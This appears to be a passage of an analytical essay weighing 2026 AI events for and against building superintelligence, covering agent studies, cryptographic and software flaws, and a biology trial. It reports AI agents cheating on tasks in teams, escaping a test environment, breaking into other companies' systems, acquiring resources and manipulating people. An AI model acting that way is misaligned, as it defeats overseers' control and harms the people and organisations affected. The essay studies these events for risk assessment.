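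So a developer who tests agents one at a time may see the 2% and miss the 44%. The two studies also suggest that what makes a team of agents useful can make it less safe. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, the agents working on flattery closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, but a forum also lets agents see one another's shortcuts. Cheating on a task is much less serious than seizing power, and Vaid's agents were ordinary current models. The finding still matters for superintelligence because the first superintelligence may well consist of many copies working together, or be built by such a team.

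### The summer escapes and the doubts of staff

In 2026 AI agents also misbehaved outside experiments. During the spring and summer, agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and onto the internet, and some later broke into other companies' systems. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was worse than the first announcements implied. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an agent manipulated people.

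Nobody designed these events as an experiment, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI systems fail. They do show that agents can pursue unintended goals together, that AI far below superintelligence can get past the barriers people built for it, and that a leading company can take weeks to tell the public. But the agents did not cause a catastrophe, and investigators could study what they had done, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

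In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Some employees propose using future models only internally. Anthropic answered that this would not make a model safe. OpenAI had not released the agents that escaped in the summer, which supports Anthropic's answer.

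The report describes opinions, and it doesn't establish how many employees hold them or how dangerous the models are. But these employees have seen the systems, and many have a financial reason to want a release. Because of their doubts, an advocate should assume a lower chance of success for an attempt in the near future, though the doubts are weaker evidence about an attempt in thirty years.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

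On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography on which the internet relies. AI did not create these flaws, which were there all along. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and told the American government before the public. They say the public faces no immediate threat and the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

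American agencies described the danger inconsistently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint statement the agency issued with two others on the same day said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if attackers do not yet know about the weaknesses but could do great damage once they do.

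One can read this as AI creating a new danger, because a flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it, and two companies now hold knowledge that a thief or a spy would value enormously. This fits Nielsen's objection about the power that even an aligned AI confers. Such research also doesn't need a giant budget. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on computing for an earlier search in which Claude discovered cryptographic weaknesses.

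The companies argue instead that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which supports her point because a third could do the same.

Which reading is right depends on how fast everyone else switches. If somebody hostile has a 5% chance each month of finding the same weaknesses, the chance that this happens within seven months, before Anthropic and OpenAI finish switching, is about 30%. For a hospital or a bank that takes four years, it is 91%. Defenders were also lucky that a replacement existed, and there may not be one ready for the next weakness. Cryptographers had developed the new standards against a different threat, future quantum computers, which is the sort of early preparation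 that defensive acceleration is meant to encourage.

### Software flaws found and fixed

Ordinary software shows what can happen when flaws are much easier to find than to fix. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to try to head off a security crisis after discovering how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The security firm VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. According to *Infosecurity Magazine* in November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. If the 217 fixes took the seven months since April, the rest would take another thirteen years at the same pace.

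AI's effect on the discovery of software flaws across the whole industry is less clear. By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes the increase mostly to AI. But an August note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), found that reports credited AI with only a small share of the overall rise, although it accounted for most of the rise in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL. Some researchers may use AI without saying so.

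The number of flaws that attackers use matters more than the total. VulnCheck put the share at about 1.4%, much as before. If that is right, the number used has roughly doubled along with the total, and more discovery has so far come with more attacks. The August note, however, found that databases of exploited flaws were growing significantly more slowly than databases of known ones. That would mean defenders are gaining some ground, because many of the new discoveries have not led to attacks.

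Theory doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) argues that attackers have a structural advantage because they need only one route that works, while defenders have to guard every route. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) points to the many layers of defense on each route. AI could help defenders strengthen these layers, for example by ruling out false alarms so quickly that people can use much more sensitive alarms.

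Nobody yet knows whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more, but even a modest advantage at each layer of defence would greatly change the chance of a breach. Suppose a company has 1,000 routes into its network, each with four layers of defence, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of beating any layer. The chance that at least one route works is about 80%. If AI helps defenders more and the 20% falls to 10%, the chance of a breach drops to about 10%. If AI helps attackers more and the 20% rises to 30%, a breach is almost certain.

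### Novices in a biology laboratory

On Sotos's formula, much depends on whether AI turns beginners into capable biologists. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory.

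The trial is better evidence than a written quiz, because laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. The evidence is still limited. If half the novices had AI and it raised the success rate on a task from 30% to 45%, a trial of this size would detect the improvement only about half the time. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026, and the trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who may have the manual skill and lack only a plan.

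The result counts against the claim that AI had already made pathogens easy to produce in 2025, but it doesn't show that AI protects people from them. Showing that would require evidence that AI shortens the time it takes to detect an outbreak or distribute a vaccine, and the case of the drug rentosertib suggests that human trials will be the slow part.

### How each side reads the year

Advocates of building advanced AI say its benefits have begun to arrive. AI solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations, helped to reduce alignment failures, and found weaknesses in cryptography before any known attacker did. In their view, a pause would postpone these benefits while leaving the other dangers in place. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* puts numbers on this view. In its example of a pause, twelve laboratories work in secret, each with a 38% chance of building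 a fatal superintelligence. All twelve must avoid doing so for humanity to survive, so the risk is 99.7%. In its example of open development, each of thirty laboratories has an 8% chance of failure, but one success is enough to save everyone, so the risk is close to zero.

The risk estimate depends almost entirely on those assumptions. If all thirty open laboratories also had to succeed, the risk would be 92%. The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that one success is enough, since an aligned system in one company would not by itself have stopped the agents that escaped from another. It would have needed the power to intervene, which returns the argument to the singleton.

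Advocates of stopping see the same abilities as evidence that time is short. In their September retrospective, Yudkowsky and colleagues recount a year in which AI agents first automated hours of programming, then reached the hacking ability of a nation state, then escaped. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows down. He concludes that if the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. Aaronson, who defends the value of the new mathematics, also wants companies to pace AI progress.

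The year's events can leave both sides' views almost unchanged because much of what happened was fairly likely on either view. Suppose someone starts with even odds that alignment is very hard. She thinks an escape like OpenAI's was 90% likely if alignment is very hard and 60% likely if it isn't, since companies make careless mistakes with any new technology. The escape raises her estimate from 50% to 60%. She also thinks a success like Chen and colleagues' was 60% likely if alignment is very hard and 80% likely if it isn't, which lowers her estimate to 53%. Someone who shares her other estimates but thinks the escape was only 20% likely if alignment isn't very hard would end up at 77%.
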